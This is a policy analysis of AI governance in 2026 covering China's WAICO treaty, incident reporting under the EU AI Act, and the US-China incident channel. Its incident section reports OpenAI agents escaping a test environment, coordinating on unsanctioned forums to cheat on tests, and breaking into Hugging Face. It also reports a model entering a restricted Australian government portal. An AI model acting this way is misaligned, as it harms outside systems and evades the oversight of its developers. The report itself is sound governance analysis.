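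Under the treaty, WAICO will match supply and demand for AI among its members, help countries build capacity, and align development strategies, rules and technical standards. It will also encourage joint science and open-source software, support convergence with the UN's work, and cooperate with other organisations. The list does not include assessing or testing frontier models, or reporting incidents. "Sharing best practices", which appears under the alignment of rules, could grow into safety work, but the treaty does not require this. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a regional communications body to which six of the first signatories belong, describes the treaty similarly. It includes safe AI among the objectives, but presents common standards, compatible systems and open source as the main functions.

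The treaty also limits WAICO to civilian AI, as the General Assembly did with the UN panel. WAICO would therefore have no mandate to examine how armed forces use the same models.

At the July conference, China also offered developing countries 5,000 places on training courses and seminars over five years. It said it would set up centres for applying AI with six regional groups, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and give 30 countries access to an AI system that warns of dangerous weather. BRICS Africa Channel's *2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference & High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance* (2026) reprints the speech in which Xi made these promises.

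| Offer | Who can use it | Contribution to frontier safety |
|---|---|---|
| Training places | Developing countries | Only if courses teach testing or oversight |
| Centres for applying AI | Six regional groups | None stated |
| Weather warnings | 30 countries | None |
| Matching supply and demand for AI | WAICO members | None |
| Open-source development | Anyone, once developers publish | Outsiders can test the models, but misuse is harder to prevent |
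| Common rules and standards | Members draft them; others can copy a published text | Possible, but WAICO has not started drafting |

Most of these are development goods, and several, such as the training places, are both rival and excludable. If the 134 countries in the UN's bloc of developing states shared the 5,000 places equally, each would receive about 37 over five years, or seven or eight a year. That could make a real difference to a small ministry. A graduate who learned to audit a model would also contribute to safety at home, though Xi did not say what the courses would teach.

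The strongest Chinese language on frontier risk is in the chair's statement from the conference, which BRICS Africa Channel also reprints. The chair warns that frontier models could threaten finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport, and asks leading companies to develop their models prudently and equip them with guardrails. The chair also asks for clear limits on what AI agents may decide and a record of what they have done, and calls for emergency response mechanisms "on a global scale" against terrorists and criminals who misuse AI.

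This is considerably more than governments wrote in New Delhi five months earlier. But a chair's statement binds nobody, and this one contains no threshold, no duty to publish test results and no procedure for reporting an accident. The conference's other documents were two action plans, one for cooperation and development and one for ethical governance, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026). Chinese diplomats finished the WAICO treaty in the same week as the statement, so China could have included emergency response among the organization's functions.

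### China's reply to the charge of free riding

Nye had worried that China might become a disruptive free rider. Xi gave the official reply in his speech, though he did not mention Nye or Kindleberger. He said that China, as a responsible major country, is "always committed to providing international public goods relating to AI".

*Guangming Daily*, a Communist Party newspaper, made the case at greater length on 15 November. Its commentary lists a Chinese contribution for every year since 2023, when China proposed a Global AI Governance Initiative. In 2024 China sponsored a UN resolution on capacity-building, which more than 140 countries co-sponsored and the General Assembly adopted by consensus. The Action Plan followed in 2025 and the WAICO treaty in 2026. The newspaper argues that China's ratification of the treaty within four months of signing it proves WAICO is not for show. It says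 China is building a stage for others while certain countries build digital walls.

This is a fairly persuasive defence against the general charge, because China has offered to pay for training, weather warnings and a new organisation whose benefits go largely to poorer countries. It is less persuasive on frontier safety. Every item on the newspaper's list is an initiative, a resolution, a plan or a step towards a treaty, and none gives other governments an assessment of a dangerous model or a warning about one.

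Chinese scholars and officials also make the same charge against the United States. In *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, an article in the state-run *Global Times*, Chen (2026) quotes Xin Qiang of Fudan University, who argues that American policymakers fear China would catch up if they slowed down or regulated more, so containing China takes attention away from safety and long-term risk. A winner-takes-all contest then makes common rules harder to write. *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*, a Chinese policy briefing from 2026, presents a choice between open, multilateral development anchored in WAICO and an American approach centred on export controls.

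Chen cites good evidence for the first part of this argument. Asked in September whether the AI industry should slow down, Trump replied that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress would not take the lead in regulating AI safety, and warned of a security threat if China moved ahead. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown, but only to the extent that American companies could keep their lead. Amodei's condition shows why race thinking is such an obstacle to restraint. China would have little reason to match a pause whose terms guarantee that it stays behind.

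Washington's view of AI as a race explains less about China's conduct. China did not join the Seoul promise on risk thresholds, even though Joe Biden was president at the time. American competition with China was already intense, so Beijing may have suspected that the thresholds served American interests. But Chinese regulators can publish what they know about Chinese models without an American partner. China is also adding to the fragmentation through WAICO, which is one more forum beside the UN Dialogue, the summits and the network of testing institutes, though its treaty directs it to work towards convergence with the UN.

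### Influence, secrecy and trust

Sceptics suspect that WAICO is mainly a way for China to gain influence. Magliveras describes it as a project that one state devised and has so far carried out, and thinks that its promoters care more about Asia and Africa than about the West. He cites an analysis from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, suggesting that China would use WAICO's work to shape discussions at the UN. The UN bodies cannot make binding law on AI, so any binding principles that WAICO agreed could become the starting point for everyone else.

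The pattern of membership fits this reading, and so do China's offers, which favour countries where its companies are looking for customers. But a country can seek influence and still provide a public good. The United States gained a great deal of influence from the Marshall Plan, which Kindleberger admired and helped to design. The treaty also opens membership to every state without conditions, and its voting rules give China no special power.

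Binding WAICO rules might help frontier safety. China has by far the strongest AI developers of any founding member, so a strict duty to test models would fall mainly on Chinese companies. Other members could press for such a duty, but many have shown more interest in access to AI and may hesitate to burden the companies that supply it.

A more serious criticism is that Chinese developers disclose less about safety than their American rivals. Chen's article unintentionally supports this criticism. To show that AI is becoming more dangerous, it cites Anthropic's announcement of four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations. It also cites OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "critical" level for cyber capabilities in OpenAI's safety framework. Both companies disclosed this information about their own models. The article praises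 China for developing and governing AI in parallel but cites no comparable disclosure from a Chinese developer.

Chinese companies may have had fewer such incidents, or they may not have disclosed them. Secrecy is harmful because it prevents outsiders from knowing which is true. No Chinese company was among the 18 that reviewed the draft of the *International AI Safety Report*. This also suggests secrecy, but it is weaker evidence because a company can publish its own tests without reviewing somebody else's report.

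Open-weight models partly make up for this. A government worried about a leading Chinese model can test it without Beijing's permission, whereas outsiders can study most of the strongest American models only through services their developers control. But once the weights are published, the model cannot be withdrawn, and the weights contain no record of what went wrong during development.

Rivals may well distrust a safety assessment from a Chinese-led organisation. WAICO has not yet produced one, but its structure gives some grounds for doubt. Bengio's report and the UN panel leave the findings to scientists, whereas WAICO leaves decisions to a Council of governments, and its treaty does not set up a scientific body. The Council could still appoint independent experts, because it has the power to create subsidiary bodies. Without them, American officials would probably dismiss a WAICO finding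 against an American model, just as Chinese officials would dismiss a finding by a body of Washington's allies.

### Whether China has stepped in

WAICO has no safety programme, although China has the money and experts for one. China could pay for a review like Bengio's, or for a laboratory to test models, without asking any other member for money.

The United States did not join WAICO, but the organisation can still do safety work without it. American membership was never likely. The treaty's call for a "non-discriminatory environment" echoes Beijing's complaints about export controls on chips, and the American government wants to set its own terms for AI. The 37 other founding members have given WAICO legitimacy in the developing world, but none of them can supply much evidence about frontier models. Governments that want an assessment of frontier risk still depend on the British-funded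 review and the UN panel.

Unlike the United States in the 1930s, which was reluctant to lead at all, China wants to lead and has offered to pay, but for goods such as training places and cooperation centres rather than published safety tests. One reason is that governments ranked capacity-building first in their submissions to the UN Dialogue. Another is that training places and cooperation centres are club goods, which China can direct to its partners, who will know that China provided them. A published safety test is a public good that would protect American hospitals as well as Kenyan ones, and it would earn China much less goodwill for the same money. A rising power that spends to gain friends will therefore tend to provide goods it can direct to particular countries, even if it is generous.

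China is also the only country that can provide some frontier-safety goods. No other government can make a Chinese company reveal the results for an unreleased model or report an accident in its laboratory. Beijing could require both under its own laws, without waiting for two more ratifications.

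## Three AI incidents of 2026 and who was warned

After an AI accident, a company can warn the people affected, tell only its own government, or say nothing. Three events of 2026 show what companies and governments did. In June an OpenAI model entered a restricted part of an Australian government website. In July OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. In December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet. The companies are all American, so these events provide far more evidence about Washington's conduct than about Beijing's.

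### The Australian health portal

Services Australia, which is responsible for the public health scheme Medicare, runs an online portal for Medicare statistics. An OpenAI research agent working on a task about medical spending got into the portal and retrieved public and non-public data. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the access to 18 June, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). It was already early morning on 19 June in Australia.

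Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the Australian government released in November at a senator's request, to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI found the episode in a retrospective review of billions of training and evaluation runs, and its security team had recorded it by 12 August. The company emailed Services Australia on 10 September. The message arrived at 2:42 in the morning in an inbox for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public. OpenAI described a "security vulnerability", offered a briefing, and said it had found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records or personal information.

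The agency's security staff found the email the next afternoon, almost 36 hours after it arrived, during a daily sweep of the inbox. They began checking the claim on Monday 14 September and confirmed the flaw on Tuesday. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's own AI Safety Institute did not hear about it until nine days after the email arrived.

By 24 September the breach was public, and Albanese said OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). He also raised it with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and ordered a forensic investigation, according to Open Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data* (2026).

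The news therefore took about 92 days to get from the portal to the prime minister's office. OpenAI took up to 54 days to record the incident and at least 29 more to tell Australia. The news then took nine days to move through the Australian government. A legal deadline for reporting would have shortened only the 29-day delay. The first delay depended on how closely OpenAI monitored its own models, and the last on whether Australia had given companies a better contact than a public inbox.

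OpenAI missed the 72-hour window proposed in the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's article by almost four weeks, even counting from 12 August. But Services Australia might never have learned of the intrusion without the company's own review. Australia had no dedicated AI safety law, though the affair has strengthened the government's case for introducing one in 2027. Although Australia is an American ally and belongs to the network of testing institutes that Britain coordinates, the warning came from OpenAI.

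### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July incident was much larger. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off, when agents escaped the test environment and looked for material to help them cheat. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

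OpenAI gave the dates in a technical report that it published on 26 August:

| Date | Event | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about activity in OpenAI's research systems | OpenAI's staff on call, who advise that the test need not stop |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face, by 16 July at the latest |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | The public, but without the link to OpenAI |
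| 19–20 July | After another alert, OpenAI connects its own agents with the break-in | Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI publishes a statement | The public |

Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it told the public quickly, within about two days of the 19 July alert. But the victim, Hugging Face, had already detected and stopped the attack and issued the first public warning. OpenAI could have warned people earlier, because it had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

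It is harder to establish which governments OpenAI told. In the statement of 21 July and its later updates, OpenAI (2026) names Hugging Face, the maker of the flawed software, a security firm and the outside investigators, but no government. METR's investigation did not cover OpenAI's handling of the incident.

That investigation also shows how much outsiders depend on a company's goodwill. OpenAI set the dates that the investigators could examine and could redact non-public information from their report, although it invited them back twice and gave them more than a thousand transcripts. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions but acknowledge that worry about discouraging developers from calling in outsiders affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. David Krueger, a researcher at the University of Montreal, put the point more harshly in Nolan (2026), *OpenAI’s AI agents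 secretly used a German wiki website*, saying that groups like METR have access only at OpenAI's discretion and want to keep it.

The White House was monitoring the incident by 23 July, according to *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment* (Revell, 2026). That was two days after OpenAI's statement, so it does not show whether the company had told the government in advance. *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) reported that the FBI declined to comment.

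Other American officials seem to have relied on what OpenAI had published. The House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) cited OpenAI's statement when they sent the company questions on 31 July. On 4 August, State Attorneys General (2026) asked OpenAI to preserve evidence, basing their concerns on "facts already in the public record".

OpenAI also disclosed the incident to the EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, according to Herbosch and Bastians' *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that the office found the documents volunteered by OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information. Anthropic received a request because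 one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission was asking both companies how many incidents there had been and where they had affected the EU. A regulator that has to ask this cannot be confident that companies have reported every incident.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

The December case was a discovery rather than an accident. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), issued on 5 December, reported that while testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They believed the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and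 did not affect the newer American standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers.

The US government briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). On 2 December, three days before the announcement, the US National Security Agency had urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the newer standards.

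The US government therefore knew before the public did and told at least one ally. These facts do not show whether the Chinese government, or any other, was also told privately before 5 December.

Staggering such a warning is reasonable, since a full description would have helped attackers before anyone could replace the affected algorithms. The short public alert was still useful to everyone because it came with a remedy. A bank in Nairobi, for example, can start moving to the newer standards without knowing how the attack works.

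The drawback of this approach is that it gives some governments a head start. An American agency that learns of a weakness early can protect its own networks, but it could also use the weakness to read other countries' messages. A government that learns later cannot tell which the agency did. Chinese officials would have particular reason to be suspicious, and American officials would have the same worry if a Chinese laboratory found such a weakness and told Beijing first.

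### What the reporting schemes require

Nolan notes that American law did not require OpenAI to disclose incidents like those of the summer. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Nolan that the transparency laws passed in the United States so far would not have covered them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that, as of July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI. China was therefore ahead of the United States in formal requirements, but other countries get no warning from a report that a Chinese company files at home unless Beijing passes it on.

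Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents and possible remedies to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Nolan gives deadlines of 15 days, or two for the most severe cases. Article 55 itself, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires a report only "without undue delay". An Australian 15-day rule running from 12 August would have required OpenAI to write by 27 August, two weeks before it did.

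A more basic difficulty is deciding which incidents count. The Act's definition, which DLA Piper (2025) reproduces, covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

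The Australian intrusion would probably fall outside this definition even if it had happened in Europe, provided OpenAI is right that the model reached no personal records. The cryptographic discovery falls outside it because nothing malfunctioned and nobody was harmed, so a company could find a way to break a widely used code and have nothing to report under Article 55.

The Hugging Face incident is the strongest candidate. Herbosch considers it reportable but warns that future ones may not be. Other lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such cases at all, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). One likely difficulty is that the Act's duties concern models that companies offer in the EU, whereas most of the damage was done by a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

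Two other OpenAI incidents show how the European duty works in practice. For about two months, OpenAI agents used a largely dormant German programming wiki to exchange tips on cheating in tests. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it. On 7 September the Commission told journalists that it had received an incident report about the wiki, but would not say when. Two members of the US Congress had earlier asked OpenAI whether it knew of cases similar to the Hugging Face incident, and one of them said the company had refused to answer. European law may therefore have given the Commission information that members of Congress could not get from OpenAI.

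The reporting duty did not work as well for the "RubyGems" incident. The Commission knew about it and was in contact with OpenAI, but the company had filed no formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026). Euractiv adds that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be before a company must report it, so OpenAI could have thought in good faith that it had no duty to do so.

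Article 73 of the Act sets a separate duty for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. The European Commission expected it to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers have since postponed it. The Commission aimed to match its draft guidance to the work of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries that includes the United States but not China.

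The OECD's Common Reporting Framework offers governments a shared format for describing AI incidents, which would make a report from Australia easier to compare with one from France. The framework cannot compel companies to report incidents. The OECD also runs an incidents monitor that automatically collects cases from news reports around the world, according to the AI Incident Database (2026). The monitor is open to everyone, but it cannot give early warning of incidents that journalists have not yet discovered.

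| Scheme | Who has to report | Who receives the warning |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, once the duty applies | National authorities |
| OECD reporting framework | Nobody, unless a government builds it into its own rules | Depends on those rules |
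| OECD incidents monitor | Nobody | The public, after the press |
| US–China incident channel | The two governments | Each other |

The last of these, agreed in September 2026, had no published threshold for a reportable incident by 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

None of these schemes would have required OpenAI to tell the Australian government about the Medicare portal. The EU's rules require reports to European authorities, so even a perfect report is a club good unless the Commission shares it. Hugging Face's notice and OpenAI's statement of 21 July were public goods because any company could use them to check its own defences. The UN scientific panel also drew on the incident for its September brief on loss of control.

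### Who decided to warn

These warnings depended on knowledge of the incident, which at first only the company, or occasionally the victim, had. Money was not an obstacle to any of them. Reviewing billions of test runs costs something, but OpenAI had already done that by the time it could have written to Australia in August.

In the Australian portal and Hugging Face incidents, OpenAI largely chose what to tell outsiders and when. Disclosure can earn trust and help defenders, but it can also attract lawsuits and investigations. The state attorneys general used OpenAI's disclosures to argue that it might have broken the law. Competitors that see this may disclose less about their own incidents. The European Commission has tried to weaken this incentive to withhold information by making clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. In September, OpenAI argued that the industry lacked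 a standard for disclosing such incidents and promised to publish a voluntary one.

The United States could have required the companies to warn foreign victims, but it did not. It showed that it had power over the leading developers and was willing to use it when it made Anthropic withdraw two models in June. In the cryptography case it briefed Britain, which is more than it is known to have done for Australia, but allies cannot count on being briefed each time.

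China's conduct was largely untested in these incidents because the companies, models and discoveries were American. China's domestic reporting mandate could give Beijing early knowledge of an accident in a Chinese laboratory, but there is no evidence from these cases on whether it would share that knowledge.

The EU did the most to turn voluntary disclosure into a duty, though it mostly acted after the incidents were public. Its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, has warned that such incidents often cross borders and are likely to recur, and is pursuing the issue through the G7, the G20 and the UN, according to Uuk. The missing piece is a duty to notify the country where the damage occurred, with a named office there to receive the notice.

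That gap would matter more if the victim were Chinese. Australia's security staff could take OpenAI's email as a report of an accident, check it and ask for a briefing. If an American AI agent had entered a health ministry's website in Beijing, and the ministry's staff had discovered the intrusion before OpenAI did, Chinese officials would have had good reason to suspect an American intelligence operation.

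## The US–China AI dialogue and incident channel

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting serious AI incidents to each other, partly so that neither would mistake the other's accident for an attack. They also agreed to a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and no third country could have supplied either arrangement.

### Geneva, Lima and Beijing

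Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to government talks on AI at their California summit in November 2023. The delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and the Foreign Ministry led the Chinese side. The White House said it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. Chinese officials objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. The two sides issued no joint statement, and no second round followed while Biden was president.

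When Biden and Xi met in Lima that November, they did agree on one sentence affirming that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment was narrow, and neither country was known to be planning otherwise. It did not define control or include a way to check compliance. For example, an officer with five minutes to act on an AI system's warning of incoming missiles would formally be in control but would have little time to question the warning.

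Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 was the first by an American president since 2017. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 17 May reports that he and Xi Jinping agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability" and that Xi would come to Washington in the autumn. Both governments later presented their AI agreement as part of this relationship. The visit was the first of four planned meetings between the presidents in a single year, a frequency Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called historic, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026).

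### The September agreement

Bessent became the main American negotiator on the subject, although he had recently warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*, 9 September 2026). On 20 September he met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York for talks on trade and AI, according to Reuters (*Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI*, 2026). At the meeting, the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan (*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

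China's Commerce Ministry described the New York session as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This explains why both governments soon called a November session the "next" one, although they had only just announced the dialogue.

Xi made his state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September and met Trump on the 24th. The White House published its account late on Friday the 25th, and China's State Council confirmed the agreement on Saturday. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts:

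| | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status of the dialogue | Established | The two sides agree to establish it |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |

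The wording is otherwise so similar that the negotiators probably worked from a common draft. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, and the White House said that both sides had agreed to use it (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese text does not use it. The Trump administration plainly uses the term for AI in general, so the difference would matter only if somebody took the term literally. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, and under that definition an accident with a present-day model would not be an "SI incident".

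The governments still had to build the channel promised in both texts. By contrast, Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that, according to the White House, the Board of Trade, a joint body for trade disputes, had already begun work that week. Wu also reports a separate plan for the two armed forces to sign a memorandum on crisis communications. Officials would therefore need to know which line to use if a military AI system malfunctioned near Taiwan.

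### How a warning would travel

Bessent has said either side should be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models, according to EconoTimes. If an American AI agent escaped from a test and got into a Chinese power company's network, its developer would have to notice and tell the US government. American officials would have to decide the incident was serious enough to report and alert their Chinese counterparts, who would have to reach both the power company and the security services investigating the intrusion. The September agreement covers only communication between the two governments.

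The first step could fail even if Washington acts in good faith. American law did not require OpenAI to report the summer's incidents, and the US government cannot pass on incidents it doesn't know about. Beijing may be better placed to do so because China requires domestic reporting.

The definition of an incident is also unsettled. The American proposal in New York concerned threats to national security, the published texts refer simply to incidents, and Bessent speaks of serious ones. An event can fit one of these descriptions but not another. If a model in a Shenzhen laboratory copied itself to another machine and engineers deleted the copy an hour later, that would be a loss of control, but it would not have threatened the United States. The weaknesses in cryptography that American companies found later in the year bear directly on national security, although no model malfunctioned.

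The governments also have not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes pointed out on 17 November. A recipient would want to know whether it could ask questions, see the agent's activity logs or warn its allies. The sender would want assurance that the recipient would not retaliate while checking the story. An attacker can also claim that an attack was an accident, so a message is most convincing if it arrives before the victim notices anything and includes details the victim can verify.

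Bessent's and He's offices appear to be in charge for now. China's Commerce Ministry said it would handle follow-up from the New York talks through the economic and trade mechanism. On 8 October a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Its spokeswoman, Mao Ning, referred the question to the "competent" Chinese department without naming it, according to the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. The Foreign Ministry had led China's delegation in Geneva, so responsibility seems to have moved.

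This arrangement has some advantages. The New York meeting was the eighth round of the trade consultations, so the two teams know each other, and both have recently reached agreements that their presidents accepted. But neither the US Treasury nor the vice premier's trade team tests AI models, and a warning that arrives overnight needs a duty officer rather than a negotiator. Until the governments name other people, there is no public evidence that the channel is more than a line between Bessent and He.

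It also ties AI to trade. In September the presidents extended their tariff truce by only two months, and its future may depend on their meeting in Miami in mid-December. A new tariff dispute could interrupt the AI talks even if neither side had changed its position on AI.

### What each side wants to discuss

Bessent gave the fullest account of the American agenda on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". According to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also mentioned the direct alert channel and said new areas of risk management would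 need attention as the technology advanced.

Testing is the most substantial item on this list. China does not belong to the network of government testing institutes, so an exchange between American and Chinese testers would connect two groups that have largely worked separately. Sharing methods could be useful even if neither side revealed any results. For example, if Chinese testers had found a reliable way to detect a model that behaves well only when its inputs look like a test, American testers could try the method on American models.

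The Chinese text of September does not mention testing. The Chinese account of the presidents' next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, published in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention it either. In its one sentence on AI, Xi says the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control. Human control is the only one of Bessent's specific items in the account, which does not mention the incident channel or the dialogue itself.

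China may still be willing to discuss these things, since official summaries are short and cover many subjects. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, gave a more detailed Chinese agenda in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article on what the November dialogue should cover. In it, a person involved in the Chinese negotiations says that there was very little time in September and that the two countries planned to take up specific questions in November.

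The article suggests three topics. The two sides could agree on how to classify and grade AI risks, including what makes a loss of control severe. They could settle which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen if one side fails to report. They could also give more countries a voice in the discussion. The proposal for the incident channel goes further than anything Bessent has said in public because it includes consequences for failing to report. But the account does not formally represent the government, and its proposals do not commit Beijing to anything until Chinese negotiators make them.

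The United States would firmly resist the proposal to involve more countries. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, welcomed dialogue with China but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Washington accepts bilateral talks partly because they involve nobody else. Excluding other countries makes an agreement easier to reach but less likely to benefit them.

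### The exchange due in November

It is unclear whether the promised November session took place. No public report of a separate meeting had emerged by early December, though officials may have met without announcing it. On 24 November, the Chinese news outlet Caixin published Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an article about what the two governments should discuss next. Its photo caption still described the next dialogue as scheduled for November.

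The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen. Washington could count that conversation as the exchange it had promised "by November", particularly since Bessent had said beforehand that the meeting would advance the dialogue. But the two leaders would not have settled in a few minutes who answers the incident line or which incidents to report.

The main result Bessent announced concerned military AI. On 20 November he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He called the agreement one of the trip's major achievements.

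If both governments confirmed the agreement, it would go well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. It would also be a change from February, when both powers declined in Spain to endorse a non-binding declaration on military AI. Bessent described the agreement as covering "any military decisions" in one account and "major" operations in another, and only the first would clearly cover a drone choosing a single target. Xinhua reported only Xi's general remark about human control and did not mention an agreement on military AI. More than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the agreement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

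### Distillation, chips and the race

The dispute over distillation is the most likely to keep technical staff from speaking freely. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This is much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. Developers everywhere use the technique, often on their own models, and it is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

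On 8 September, twelve days before Bessent met He in New York, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July. An American official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

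The dispute makes Bessent's proposed exchange on testing harder. American experts may have to describe what a model can do, and which questions bring out its dangerous abilities, to explain how they test for them. A company that believes its Chinese competitors are copying its models will not want its government to share this information. The accused Chinese companies have little reason to let Beijing tell Washington about their accidents when American agencies are already collecting evidence against them.

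A distilled model can acquire a stronger model's abilities without all of its safeguards, which is a danger to both China and the United States. The two governments could discuss how to test such models without first agreeing on whether the copying was legitimate.

The older dispute over chips, which helped to divide the Geneva talks, is not formally part of the new dialogue, whose published terms mention neither chips nor export controls. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Nvidia's H200 remained the most advanced chip that China could buy under licence. Disagreements over chips and export controls were still unresolved after the Shenzhen meeting, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade,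 tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

Keeping chip export controls out of the dialogue was probably necessary. Washington regards the controls as a matter of national security and would not trade them for an incident channel, and a dialogue that had to settle them first would never reach AI accidents. However, leaving them out makes Chinese cooperation more fragile, because officials in Beijing may reasonably ask why they should disclose the failures of Chinese models to a government that is trying to slow their development.

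Bessent argues that safety and competition can be kept apart. In a November interview, he said that the military agreement had nothing to do with competition, and also that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Sending a warning after an accident fits this position fairly well because it does not slow anybody's research, but restraint does not, and Trump has shown little interest in it. When he agreed to the alert system in September, he also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

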